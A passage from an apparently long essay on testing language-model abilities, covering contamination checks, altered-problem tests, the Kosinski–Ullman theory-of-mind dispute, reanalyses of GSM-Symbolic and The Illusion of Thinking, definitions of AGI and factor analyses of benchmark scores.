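If a model can solve a kind of problem in general, it should still succeed when details that don't affect what the problem requires are changed. Researchers use this to tell a general ability from a remembered answer. They change details in problems the model gets right and compare its success rates before and after. Replacing the fox with a cow in the river-crossing riddle was a test of this kind, but it used only one altered problem. In a controlled version, researchers use many problems, choose the changes in advance and count every result.

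Researchers can change a problem in several ways. One example problem is "Anna buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3 eggs. How many unbroken eggs does she have?" The answer is 21.

| Change | Example | What continued success makes less likely | What else could explain a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and objects | Tariq buys 4 packs of 6 tiles and breaks 3 | The model is repeating a text it has seen | An unusual word or format |
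| New numbers | Anna buys 7 boxes of 8 eggs and breaks 5 | The model has memorised the answer 21 | Harder arithmetic |
| Altered rule | The answer must be in base 9, which makes it 23 | The model knows only the usual procedure | Misunderstanding the new rule |
| Irrelevant fact | Two of the boxes are blue | The model uses every number in the text | A reasonable guess that the fact must matter |
| Newly written problem | A ferry puzzle with the same steps, written after the model's training ended | The model has seen this problem | The new problem is harder |
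| Rising difficulty | Anna makes ten purchases and breaks eggs after each | The model can handle only short problems | Small slips add up, or the answer becomes too long |

No single change rules out every other explanation for a model's success. A model that has memorised the steps for word problems about eggs will pass when the names and numbers change, and may fail only when the rule changes.

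*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested models on tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. In base 9, 15 + 27 is 43, because 5 + 7 makes one nine and three left over. GPT-4 did much worse at this than at ordinary addition. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rule, which helps to separate a failure to calculate from a failure to follow the instructions. GPT-4's drop in performance shows that a score on ordinary addition is a poor guide to how well the model adds under an unfamiliar rule. It doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 had only memorised sums, because most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9.

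### Looking for problems in the training data

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test problems. Only someone who has the data can do this, and the search can miss reworded or translated problems.

Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. They can give the model the first half of a test problem and see whether it reproduces the second half word for word. If it does, that is good evidence that the text was in the training data, as with the hidden code from BIG-bench. The text may have been there even if the model fails, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Outsiders can also compare the model's scores on problems published before and after the date when its training data end. A sudden drop at that date suggests contamination, unless the later problems are harder.

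None of these checks can rule out contamination in a closed model, or in one whose parameters are public but whose training data is secret. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, for example, but Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text it was trained on.

Writing new problems is the best protection, but it works only until the problems appear online. Even before then, the training data may contain similar problems, and it can be hard to say how similar is too similar. A dispute in psychology was largely about that question.

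### Do language models track what people believe?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists often test children for it with false-belief tasks. In one type, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. A child who understands the story will say that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate, even though the child knows it contains popcorn. In another type, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. To pass, the child has to say that John will look for the cat in the basket.

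Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 such tasks to a series of OpenAI models. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, which he compared to the performance of children aged three and a half. The second solved about 70%, which he compared to that of six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 solved 90%. He suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict language, since stories are full of people with different beliefs.

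Within weeks, Ullman changed the popcorn and cat stories in four ways each (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). Each change was meant to make the usual answer wrong, but GPT-3.5 still gave it.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the usual, now wrong, answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
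| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The basket and box are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about what Mark thinks, and Mark moved the cat | 99% |

These failures are evidence against the claim that GPT-3.5 was keeping track of beliefs. In the last popcorn story, Sam put the popcorn in the bag herself, so her own label should not fool her. We would expect the model's error if it had learned that characters in such stories believe labels.

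The cat stories are less clear tests. In the story with the phone call, John believes Mark's promise to move the cat, but the story ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. That might make a person hesitate too. Giving the same stories to people would show how often the wording misleads them.

The wording of the question mattered too. When GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam believed was in the transparent bag, it gave "chocolate" a 95% probability. When the sentence was about what she loved eating, "popcorn" led with 58%. Ullman had first reported that the model failed this second version as well, but his prompt contained a stray double space, and with it "chocolate" led by 53% to 39%. An extra space doesn't change what Sam believes, so at least some of the variation in these answers has nothing to do with beliefs.

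### How much should one failure count?

Ullman argued that a few telling failures should outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Calling it over 99% successful at multiplication would be silly, because the failure suggests that it memorised a table.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had used only two of the 40 tasks, and that you can't work out from a few failures how often a model succeeds. He also said that failures can have causes unrelated to the ability being tested, just as a poor child may miss a question on an intelligence test because they don't know what a regatta is. GPT-3.5 might have failed with the transparent bag because it didn't understand transparency.

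Kosinski and Ullman were partly answering different questions. A few clear failures are enough to refute the claim that a model solves these tasks whatever the details, but testing the claim that it solves most tasks of this kind requires a success rate over a fair sample. Ullman's examples were not such a sample, since he didn't list every case he tried. Kosinski's original 90% was no better as an estimate of general ability, because a model could score 90% by always saying that the character is wrong.

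Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time. The study found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This supports Kosinski's suspicion about the cause, but it is only a limited defence of the models, because working out what a person can see is part of working out what they believe. A model that needs this stated explicitly will often misjudge people in ordinary stories.

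### The revised test

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski then rebuilt his test to meet these objections. Each false-belief story came with three control stories in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the popcorn bag story, Sam looks inside, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in the bag. Each of these four stories also had a reversed version in which popcorn and chocolate swapped places. A model had to answer two questions about each of the eight stories, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, and it solved the task only if it got all 16 right.

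The controls rule out the strategy of always saying the character is wrong. They also check whether a model can follow the story at all. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends true-belief stories for this purpose too.

| Model | Original test | After revising the stories | After adding the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
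| GPT-4 | 95% | – | 75% |

GPT-3.5's score fell sharply, so Ullman was right to distrust it. But the last drop, to 20%, could have happened even if the controls were no harder for GPT-3.5 than the false-belief stories. A model that passed each of the four kinds of story 60% of the time, independently, would pass all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Ullman's examples suggest that GPT-3.5 tended to say that characters were mistaken, but we would need its score on each kind of story to find out.

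GPT-4's 75% is much harder to attribute to guessing or memorisation. A model guessing between two words would get all 16 answers right about once in 65,000 tries. Memorised answers wouldn't help much, because small changes to the stories reverse the right answer. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the original scenarios in August 2021, and Kosinski says the models' training data were collected before September 2021. The data certainly included similar stories. Kosinski accepts this, but replies that children also learn about beliefs from stories.

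His comparison with six-year-olds is weaker because the models and the children took different tests under different rules. The children's scores came from an analysis of 178 earlier studies, and he says he scored the models more strictly than researchers usually score children. "On a par with six-year-olds" is therefore at best a rough description.

GPT-4 was also less consistent than its passing results suggest. When Sam had looked into the bag, GPT-4 correctly answered that she would tell a friend about popcorn. But when Kosinski sampled 1,000 answers at a higher temperature, 11.5% of them were "chocolate". He scored the tasks at the lowest temperature, where such errors rarely appear.

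### Later tests with people for comparison

Later researchers gave people and models the same questions. In a 2024 comparison described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and did better than people on tests of irony. On *ToMBench* (2024), a benchmark that covers many kinds of social reasoning, GPT-4 beat people on false-belief questions but averaged 75.3% across all tasks, compared with 85.4% for people. Since people got about one question in seven wrong, a perfect score would have been an unfair standard for human-like ability.

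The gap between the false-belief questions and the rest suggests that success on the false-belief test doesn't carry over fully to other social reasoning. The test may be a good sign of wider ability in children, because a child who passes has usually spent years dealing with people and hasn't read the research on the test. Ullman makes the related point that one can trust the test for people and still doubt it for machines.

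*Doing Things with Words* (2025) turned the false-belief task into a choice of action. The model had to work out what a speaker with a false belief meant by a remark and then choose what to do. Unlike people, GPT-4 frequently chose an action without properly interpreting the remark or the speaker's belief. The extra step makes this task harder than naming a container, but the task is closer to what people use theory of mind for.

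Newer models do better in games where they must outguess an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 67 people and seven groups of model runs play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, against a computer employer that decides whether to inspect. The computer adapted to the player's choices over 150 rounds. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 26.6 on average, not significantly different from people's scores. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 18.5, DeepSeek 18.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2, all well below people.

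The team also had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. Models have biases about the words "rock", "paper" and "scissors", so they played with the letters J, Q and Z instead. GPT-5 adjusted its strategy to the opponent and did better than people. Each game unfolds differently, so a memorised answer to a well-known story would help little. That makes the result stronger evidence of a flexible ability than another high score on the popcorn task would be.

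### Altered school mathematics

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that researchers have used for years to compare models. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) suspected that contamination had inflated the scores. To build their test, GSM-Symbolic, they turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They tested 25 models, reported that scores fell consistently on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

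Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The main reason for caution is that the test had only 100 original problems. If a model's true success rate is 80%, its score on 100 similar problems will fall between about 72% and 88% in 19 cases out of 20, so a drop of three or four points could easily be luck. Making 50 versions of each problem doesn't solve this, because 50 versions of one problem are much less informative than 50 different problems. Długosz and colleagues therefore allowed each template to have its own difficulty in their analysis.

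A fall in all 25 models' scores would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the models faced the same problems. If the originals happened to be easier than the new versions, every model would tend to score lower on the new ones. The new versions did contain larger numbers on average, and language models make more mistakes with larger numbers. After Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, half of the remaining significant changes disappeared.

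The team also rewrote the original prompt's eight worked examples in plainer language, with headings for the known quantities and the goal, or as short computer programs. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant in any of the new formats. A model whose success depends on how the worked examples are formatted isn't reliable, but its failures aren't simply due to an inability to reason about the problem.

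This re-test weakens the sweeping conclusion of 2025 but doesn't prove the opposite. A change that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially with so few original problems. Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models, and the eight models with significant changes were all small, so the results are little evidence about the leading models of 2026. They also didn't re-test the versions with irrelevant facts or extra difficulty, which may be harder than new names and numbers.

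### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Apple researchers gave puzzles of increasing size to models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

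The Tower of Hanoi is attractive as a test because its rules and method stay the same as the stack grows, but the length of the answer grows very quickly. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Alex Lawsen and other critics objected that a full list of moves for the largest puzzles was longer than the models were allowed to write. At ten tokens per move, fifteen disks would need more than 300,000 tokens.

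Small errors also matter more as the number of disks grows. A player who gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete ten disks without a mistake on only about 36% of attempts, and will almost never complete fifteen. People's performance would collapse too if they had no chance to correct mistakes. Lawsen suggested asking for a program that prints the moves, so that the model doesn't have to write every step. This is a fair test of whether the model knows the method, but it doesn't test whether the model can carry it out over many steps, which some uses require.

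Another of the puzzles, a river crossing, had a more embarrassing fault. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the test included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. The original scores on these cases therefore can't be used to judge the models.

The output limit and the impossible puzzles that critics pointed to don't explain every failure, because models also failed some small, solvable river crossings whose answers take only a few lines. So the Apple study found real weaknesses, but the total collapse on the largest puzzles was partly due to how the researchers set up the test. They could have avoided much of the argument by checking that every puzzle had a solution and that a correct answer fit within the output limit.

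### Control systems

Another way to check a test is to give it to a system that lacks the ability in question. If a simple program can get the same score, the score doesn't show that a model has the ability. The three crude rules that explained most of BERT's success are an example. This control can show that a test is weak, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the program's trick, since the model may get the same score by a better method.

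Sohail and colleagues' inspection game shows why such controls are useful. The team also tried a prompt that made models predict the employer's choice before choosing their own. Scores rose for all three models given this prompt, and GPT-4.1 reached 27.8, about as good as people. DeepSeek and Gemini scored much higher with the prompt even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than a coin toss and Gemini's were worse. Players who switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more, so a higher score could come partly from less predictable play, without any insight into the employer.

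The team also fitted several simple models to the players' choices. One learned only from the points it had won and ignored the opponent, while another considered how its own choices would influence the employer. The second model fitted the human players best. However, its lead over a model that chooses at random with fixed odds was only about 2.3 standard errors, not far above the two that researchers usually require before they rule out luck. Fitting models is a better test of theory of mind than comparing total scores, because it tests whether the pattern of choices requires a player who thinks about the opponent.

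Da Pelo and colleagues apply the idea of a control to Centaur, a model whose developers have proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. The developers trained Llama 3.1 further on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments, and the resulting model predicts people's choices well. Da Pelo and colleagues object that a system can match people's behaviour without working as people do. In their framework, LAPITHS, they therefore compare a model with other systems and also assess how closely its mechanism resembles the human one.

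The comparison used a game in which a player chooses between two rockets, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then between two aliens who may hand over treasure. A system's score is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower is better, and guessing by coin toss scores 0.693. The right-hand column below converts each score back into a typical probability.

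| System | Score | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieved information | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with retrieved information | 0.55 | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 with retrieved information | 0.58 | 56% |
| A standard psychological model of the game | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |

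The controls fit human choices nearly as well as Centaur did, without any training on the psychology experiments. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good fit is easier to get than Centaur's developers implied.

However, these controls were large language models, and the information they retrieved included which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, which human players could learn only by choosing. Without that information, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to what a coin toss would score. Four of the five controls also scored significantly worse than Centaur, and the team had to estimate the controls' probabilities from repeated answers, while Centaur's came directly from the model. The comparison shows that a similar score can come from a different source of information, but not that a system with no relevant ability could match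 Centaur.

The team's test with brain scans shows more clearly how a measure can be too easy. Language models produced patterns of brain activity that correlated with real ones at up to 0.93, but the instructions included an example pattern. A model could do well by repeating something close to the example every time, without predicting how the activity changed from one decision to the next.

The other half of LAPITHS rates Centaur's mechanism poorly, partly because the model's memory isn't limited to three or four items as a person's is. That is a sensible objection to a theory of how people think, but it would be a poor reason to deny that a model can play the game.

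## Broad test scores and the argument that they show general intelligence

The altered stories and puzzles each tested one ability, but a claim of AGI covers many. The usual evidence for such a claim is high scores on many tests. How strongly those scores support it depends on what "general" means, and researchers have defined the word so differently that the same model can qualify under one definition and not another.

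### Four definitions of generality

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 existing definitions of intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025, *On the Measure of a Model*). Legg and Hutter also wrote this as a formula, in which an agent's intelligence is the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all environments that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. The formula also doesn't set a score above which an agent counts as intelligent.

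*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the computer scientist François Chollet's 2019 objection that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. If one player reaches a certain chess rating after 500 games and another needs five million, they are equally skilled, but the quicker learner is more intelligent on Chollet's definition.

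*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system's breadth separately from its performance. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance is emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman, depending on how it compares with people. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, and "expert" means at least as good as the 90th percentile. A chess program can therefore be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot can be general but only emerging.

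*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed scheme. It defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency at them. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests for people. Each of ten domains counts for a tenth of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI. The table shows how much of the available credit two OpenAI models earned in each domain.

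| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

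GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning about new problems, which is hard to reconcile with the Microsoft team's claim that it solved novel and difficult tasks. The difference may be partly due to the choice of tasks, because the scheme from Hendrycks and colleagues is a list of things to check by hand, and two assessors could choose different examples. The scheme also leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't present the total score as a forecast of how much work a model could automate.

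### One uneven profile, different verdicts

GPT-5's column is a good test of the definitions because it is so uneven.

| Definition | What matters in the profile | Verdict on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Success across all environments, with simple ones counting most | Probably more intelligent than GPT-4, but no line separates general from not general |
| Chollet | Reasoning about new problems and retaining what was learned | Undecided without knowing how much training each skill took, though the zero for storage counts against it |
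| *Levels of AGI* | The level reached over a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills | High in mathematics, much lower as a general system |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in every domain | Not AGI, since it falls short in eight of the ten |

The total of 57% does not show most of this. A model that scored 57% in every domain would get the same total, but it would be far worse than GPT-5 at mathematics and, unlike GPT-5, could remember yesterday's conversation. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. He proposes the generalised mean, which raises each domain score s to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. This is the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. The weakest domains count for more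 as p falls.

An earlier version of GPT-5's profile totalled 58%. Using the same model answers, Fourati gets 58% at p = 1, 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1. He prefers the average over the whole range, which is 24%.

The 16% depends on an arbitrary choice of what to substitute for a zero score. A geometric mean multiplies the domains together, so one zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with one part in a million, which gives about 15% on the profile in the table. Replacing it with 1% would give 39%, and no practical test of memory could distinguish between these two floors. Fourati also points out that his 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. His complaint about the average is still sound, and the simplest remedy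 is to publish the ten scores without a total.

The definition is also ambiguous about the test set-up. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, agrees that the systems of 2025 fail the human-profile test, but notes that the definition doesn't specify whether prompted performance is enough. If a harness lets GPT-5 save notes to a file and read them the next day, assessors may disagree about whether GPT-5 has long-term memory or is only relying on the file.

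### What a test can miss, and what it can pick up by mistake

All of these verdicts depend on the construct validity of the tests, where the construct is the ability that a test should measure.

A test can omit part of the ability it is meant to measure. An arithmetic test is a poor test of mathematics because it contains no geometry or proofs, and GPT-4's mock job interviews similarly did not test memory. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers such omissions a central threat to validity in research on language models, where people often choose test data because it is available.

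A test can also measure something other than the construct. The inference test that BERT passed largely measured word overlap. A multiple-choice test partly measures guessing, and a contaminated one partly measures memory. The same test can also leave out part of the construct, so a high score may overstate one ability and provide no evidence about another.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write that a measurement (M) supports an inference (I) only together with certain assumptions (A), or M ∧ A → I. Suppose that a model answers 90% of 1,000 algebra questions correctly. If the questions were independent random draws from one source and the model had not trained on them, we can infer that it would correctly answer between about 88% and 92% of further questions from that source. To infer that the model is good at mathematics, we also need to assume that these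 questions represent mathematics. Testing it on another million algebra questions would narrow the first estimate but would not show whether that assumption is true.

Benchmark developers often give no evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to measure, a property called construct validity. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found such evidence for 53.4% of them. Only 16% included estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models.

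### Is there a general ability behind the scores?

Freiesleben recommends stating in advance how different measures should relate, then checking whether they do. Psychologists call this building a nomological network. In CHC theory, number sequences and logical syllogisms are both reasoning tasks, so scores on them should rise and fall together. Both should also be related to working memory, a separate ability. If scores on a new "reasoning" benchmark correlated more strongly with vocabulary scores than with scores on other reasoning tests, we would have good grounds to think the benchmark had the wrong name.

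The network in this example comes from research on people, and abilities may be organised differently in language models. Freiesleben accepts this but would still start from the human network, because people who hear that a model "reasons" will take the word in its human sense. Researchers can also give the same model hundreds of tests, which psychologists can't easily do with human volunteers.

For general intelligence, the relevant prediction is more than a century old. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general factor, g, to account for it. Applied to AI, a simple factor model writes a model's score on a test as

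score = loading × G + remainder,

where G belongs to the model, the loading belongs to the test, and the remainder covers special skills and error. If one factor is enough, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore have a correlation of 0.72. Researchers estimate the loadings from all the correlations together and see how much one factor leaves over.

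Zhu and Krakauer each ran such an analysis and describe earlier ones by Ilić and Gignac (2024), Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Maimon and colleagues (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) contains another.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, about 66% of the variation |
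| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | One component, 79% |

In people, the leading component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, so models' scores correlate even more strongly than people's. The number of factors a researcher finds depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding them, which helps explain how Maimon and colleagues found eight.

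These percentages are weaker evidence of a general ability than they seem. If we tested children aged from six to sixteen, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic would all be correlated, because all three increase with age. Size plays a similar role in language models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor on a public leaderboard largely reflected the number of parameters. The factor disappeared when he used a statistical model that separated size from ability. But size doesn't explain all of the correlation. Zhu reports that removing its effect from the same leaderboard lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial.

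Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used the release date instead. It explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing its effect cut that factor's share of the tests' common variation from 74.5% to about 60%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 percentage points and reported the actual 14.9 as a failed prediction. Newer models really are better, so removing the effect of release date also removes some real progress. Many of the 96 configurations were the same model at different settings, so they provide less information than 96 separate models would.

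Krakauer suggests that the general factor may be weakening. On four tests, the leading component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that specialise in long chains of reasoning. The second group contained just four models, so the leading component had to account for at least a third of the variation whatever their scores, and one unusual model could change the result completely. Krakauer calls such results provisional.

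A more basic problem is that factor analysis examines differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a sample scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test has no effect on the general factor. There can therefore be a strong general factor even if every model lacks the same important ability. A strong factor shows that models which are better at some of the tests are usually better at the others, but it can't show that any of them is good at everything a person can do.

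Finding a general factor also doesn't explain why the scores correlate. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a single capacity that produces the scores, and psychologists have argued about the second idea for a century. Tests may correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills. For language models, shared training data is another possible cause. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they found "artificial general achievement", because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than the ability to deal with new problems.

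If the scores reflect a single general ability, an estimate of that ability should also predict results on a test that wasn't used to make the estimate. Zhu checked this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. With the prediction methods that worked best, three factors predicted scores better than one, both on the four benchmarks meant to represent paid work and on the other eight. The gain was small, about 0.04 in squared error on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1, and with a different family of methods one factor did better. So one number summarises these tests well but probably loses some useful information.

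Dhar and colleagues propose dropping the hidden ability and defining generality as average performance over a stated range of tasks. They show that two models can have the same average even if one fails only at the hardest problems and the other fails at trivial ones, so evaluators should also report how success changes with difficulty. This is a more modest goal than measuring intelligence, and easier to achieve. But evaluators still have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, so the test can still omit part of the ability.

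### The argument from behaviour

The best-known case for saying that AGI has arrived doesn't rely on factor models. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, argue from the breadth and quality of what current models do. As Johnson describes the commentary for the University of California, and Daily Nous quotes from it, the argument has roughly these steps:

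1. People have general intelligence, and we credit them with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. We should judge machines by the same standard.
3. The leading language models behave in a way that meets this standard.
4. General intelligence is the best explanation of such behaviour.
5. Therefore these models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the claim about the models' behaviour into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, as in a Turing test, where judges exchange typed messages and try to tell a machine from a person. The middle is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say models have reached the lower two, and that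 demanding the highest would be unfair because hardly any human reaches it either.

They also reject as unreasonable the requirements that a generally intelligent system be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or have a body. They point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.

This argument is stronger than the one in the 2023 report on GPT-4 because it rests on many standard tests as well as examples. But the tiers have gaps. Judges in a 2025 study took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real people for human, which shows that it was good at seeming human in a short conversation. Olympiads and PhD-level problems come from a few fields where correct answers are easy to check. Neither tier requires a system to remember what it learned days earlier, and GPT-5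 scored zero on that despite earning full marks in mathematics.

Defenders can reply that a person with severe amnesia keeps their general intelligence, and one commenter at Daily Nous made roughly this comparison. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats memory as essential to intelligence, but it is less convincing if AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks, because an adult with severe amnesia can't do most jobs either.

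The philosopher Daniel Story noticed a related inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues treat general intelligence. They first describe it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Later, they respond to critics who bring up tasks that involve a body by calling that requirement an anthropocentric bias, although their own definition was about humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". If the terms differ, current models could have general intelligence without being AGI.

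The commentary's position on learning depends even more plainly on the definition of intelligence. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. The two do play equally well, but on Chollet's definition, a test of intelligence should measure the difference in how long they took to learn. More benchmark results could not settle this disagreement, since the two sides could accept all the same scores.

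### Replies about mechanism, and why some prove too much

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that the commentary weakens the historical meaning of AGI and mistakes test performance for intelligence. The paper is the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks and others, so he has endorsed a standard that GPT-5 failed.

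Their best evidence is of models getting right answers for the wrong reasons. In medical studies they cite, models stayed accurate after researchers removed key information from the questions, yet became unreliable after small changes elsewhere. If a model gets the right answer without the information a doctor would need, the test is measuring something other than medical reasoning. They also cite Loru and colleagues (2025), who asked people and models to rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models tended to answer confidently.

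This last finding would matter to anyone who relied on the ratings. But it is partly a difference in behaviour, so an evaluator could detect it by scoring confidence as well as the final rating. It shows that the usual tests omit something, but not that behaviour in general is the wrong kind of evidence.

Other critics reject the appeal to behaviour more completely. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, imagined an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test without being intelligent. He also compared judging models to judging apples in a shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but a careful shopper would stop trusting a glance after learning that a nearby factory makes convincing fakes.

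Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, argues that only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built language models and know the principle they operate on, statistical optimisation for predicting tokens. He thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do without adding intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the case for general intelligence to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of.

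Vannacci's argument could also be used to deny that people are intelligent. He says that we credit people with intelligence when no other explanation of their behaviour is available. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of cells and chemistry, by his reasoning we would have to conclude that people had never been intelligent. But fully explaining how a system works at one level doesn't rule out a true description at another. We can know every line of a chess program and still correctly say that it plays chess well.

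Token prediction is also too general a description to establish what a model learned to do, because the same training can produce different ways of solving a task. In Nanda and colleagues' clock-arithmetic network, it produced both memorised answers and a general method.

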